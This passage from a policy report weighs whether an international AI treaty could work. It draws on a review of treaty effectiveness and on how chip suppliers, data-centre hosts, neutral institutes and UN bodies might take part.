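These three cases are famous and may not be typical of treaties in general. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) reviews 224 studies of treaties' effects and combines the results of the 82 better ones.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their members intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to improve those results. Treaties that worked seemed to do so more by changing what governments saw as normal than through slow legal processes.

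The review gives reason to doubt that the steps the United States and China took in 2026 will work, because they concern security and have no enforcement. It offers somewhat more support for a certification scheme that controls access to markets. But a trade penalty won't necessarily make a promise hold. Governments usually sign trade agreements because they want the trade, and each side can respond to a breach by withdrawing benefits that the other enjoys every day. A government that expected superintelligence to decide its future might accept years of lost trade to get it.

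The evidence also has limits. Governments choose which treaties to join and how strict to make them, so treaties with enforcement may do better partly because their members already meant to comply. Very successful treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol, can be hard to study because almost every country joins, leaving few for comparison. And a review of averages can't settle how a treaty would work between two states that each feared losing control of the same technology. Still, given the review's findings, anyone who expects an AI agreement without penalties to work needs to show why.

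### States without frontier developers

Most governments have no frontier developer to slow down, but a treaty would need several of them to join. A register of chips would have large gaps without the Netherlands and Taiwan, or without South Korea, which makes much of the chips' memory. Other countries host data centres, and a developer that can't buy chips at home may use someone else's there. The new American rules on rented computing power address this practice. If one well-connected country stayed out of a treaty, developers could move there.

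Countries that supply chips or host data centres could therefore ask for compute, investment or a share of the gains in return for their cooperation. A country with neither has much less to bargain with, although an AI disaster could harm its people just as badly. The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten more years to comply and, from 1990, money to pay for the change. Members had a practical reason to be generous, because China and India could have become large producers of the banned chemicals. Few countries could make a similar threat to develop frontier AI.

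Smaller states can also supply neutral judges. In the conditional treaty, a third institute would settle disagreements between the American and Chinese institutes. Each side might trust an institute from a country such as Singapore or Switzerland more than the other side's. The third institute would need enough experts and computing power to test the most advanced models, which is expensive for a country that doesn't build them.

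States without a weapon have sometimes started the talks to control it. Ireland first proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958, ten years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The General Assembly backed the idea unanimously in 1961, but it became a treaty only after the United States and the Soviet Union wanted one. By contrast, 122 states voted in 2017 for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons altogether. It came into force in 2021, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined.

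China says it wants more countries to take part in governing AI, and Yuyuan Tantian lists wider participation among the topics for the dialogue. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue. These give other governments a shared source of evidence and a place to speak, which could help them agree on how serious the danger is. Neither gives those governments power over a developer in California or Hangzhou. To gain that power, they would have to act together on what they control, such as chips, data centres and access to their markets.
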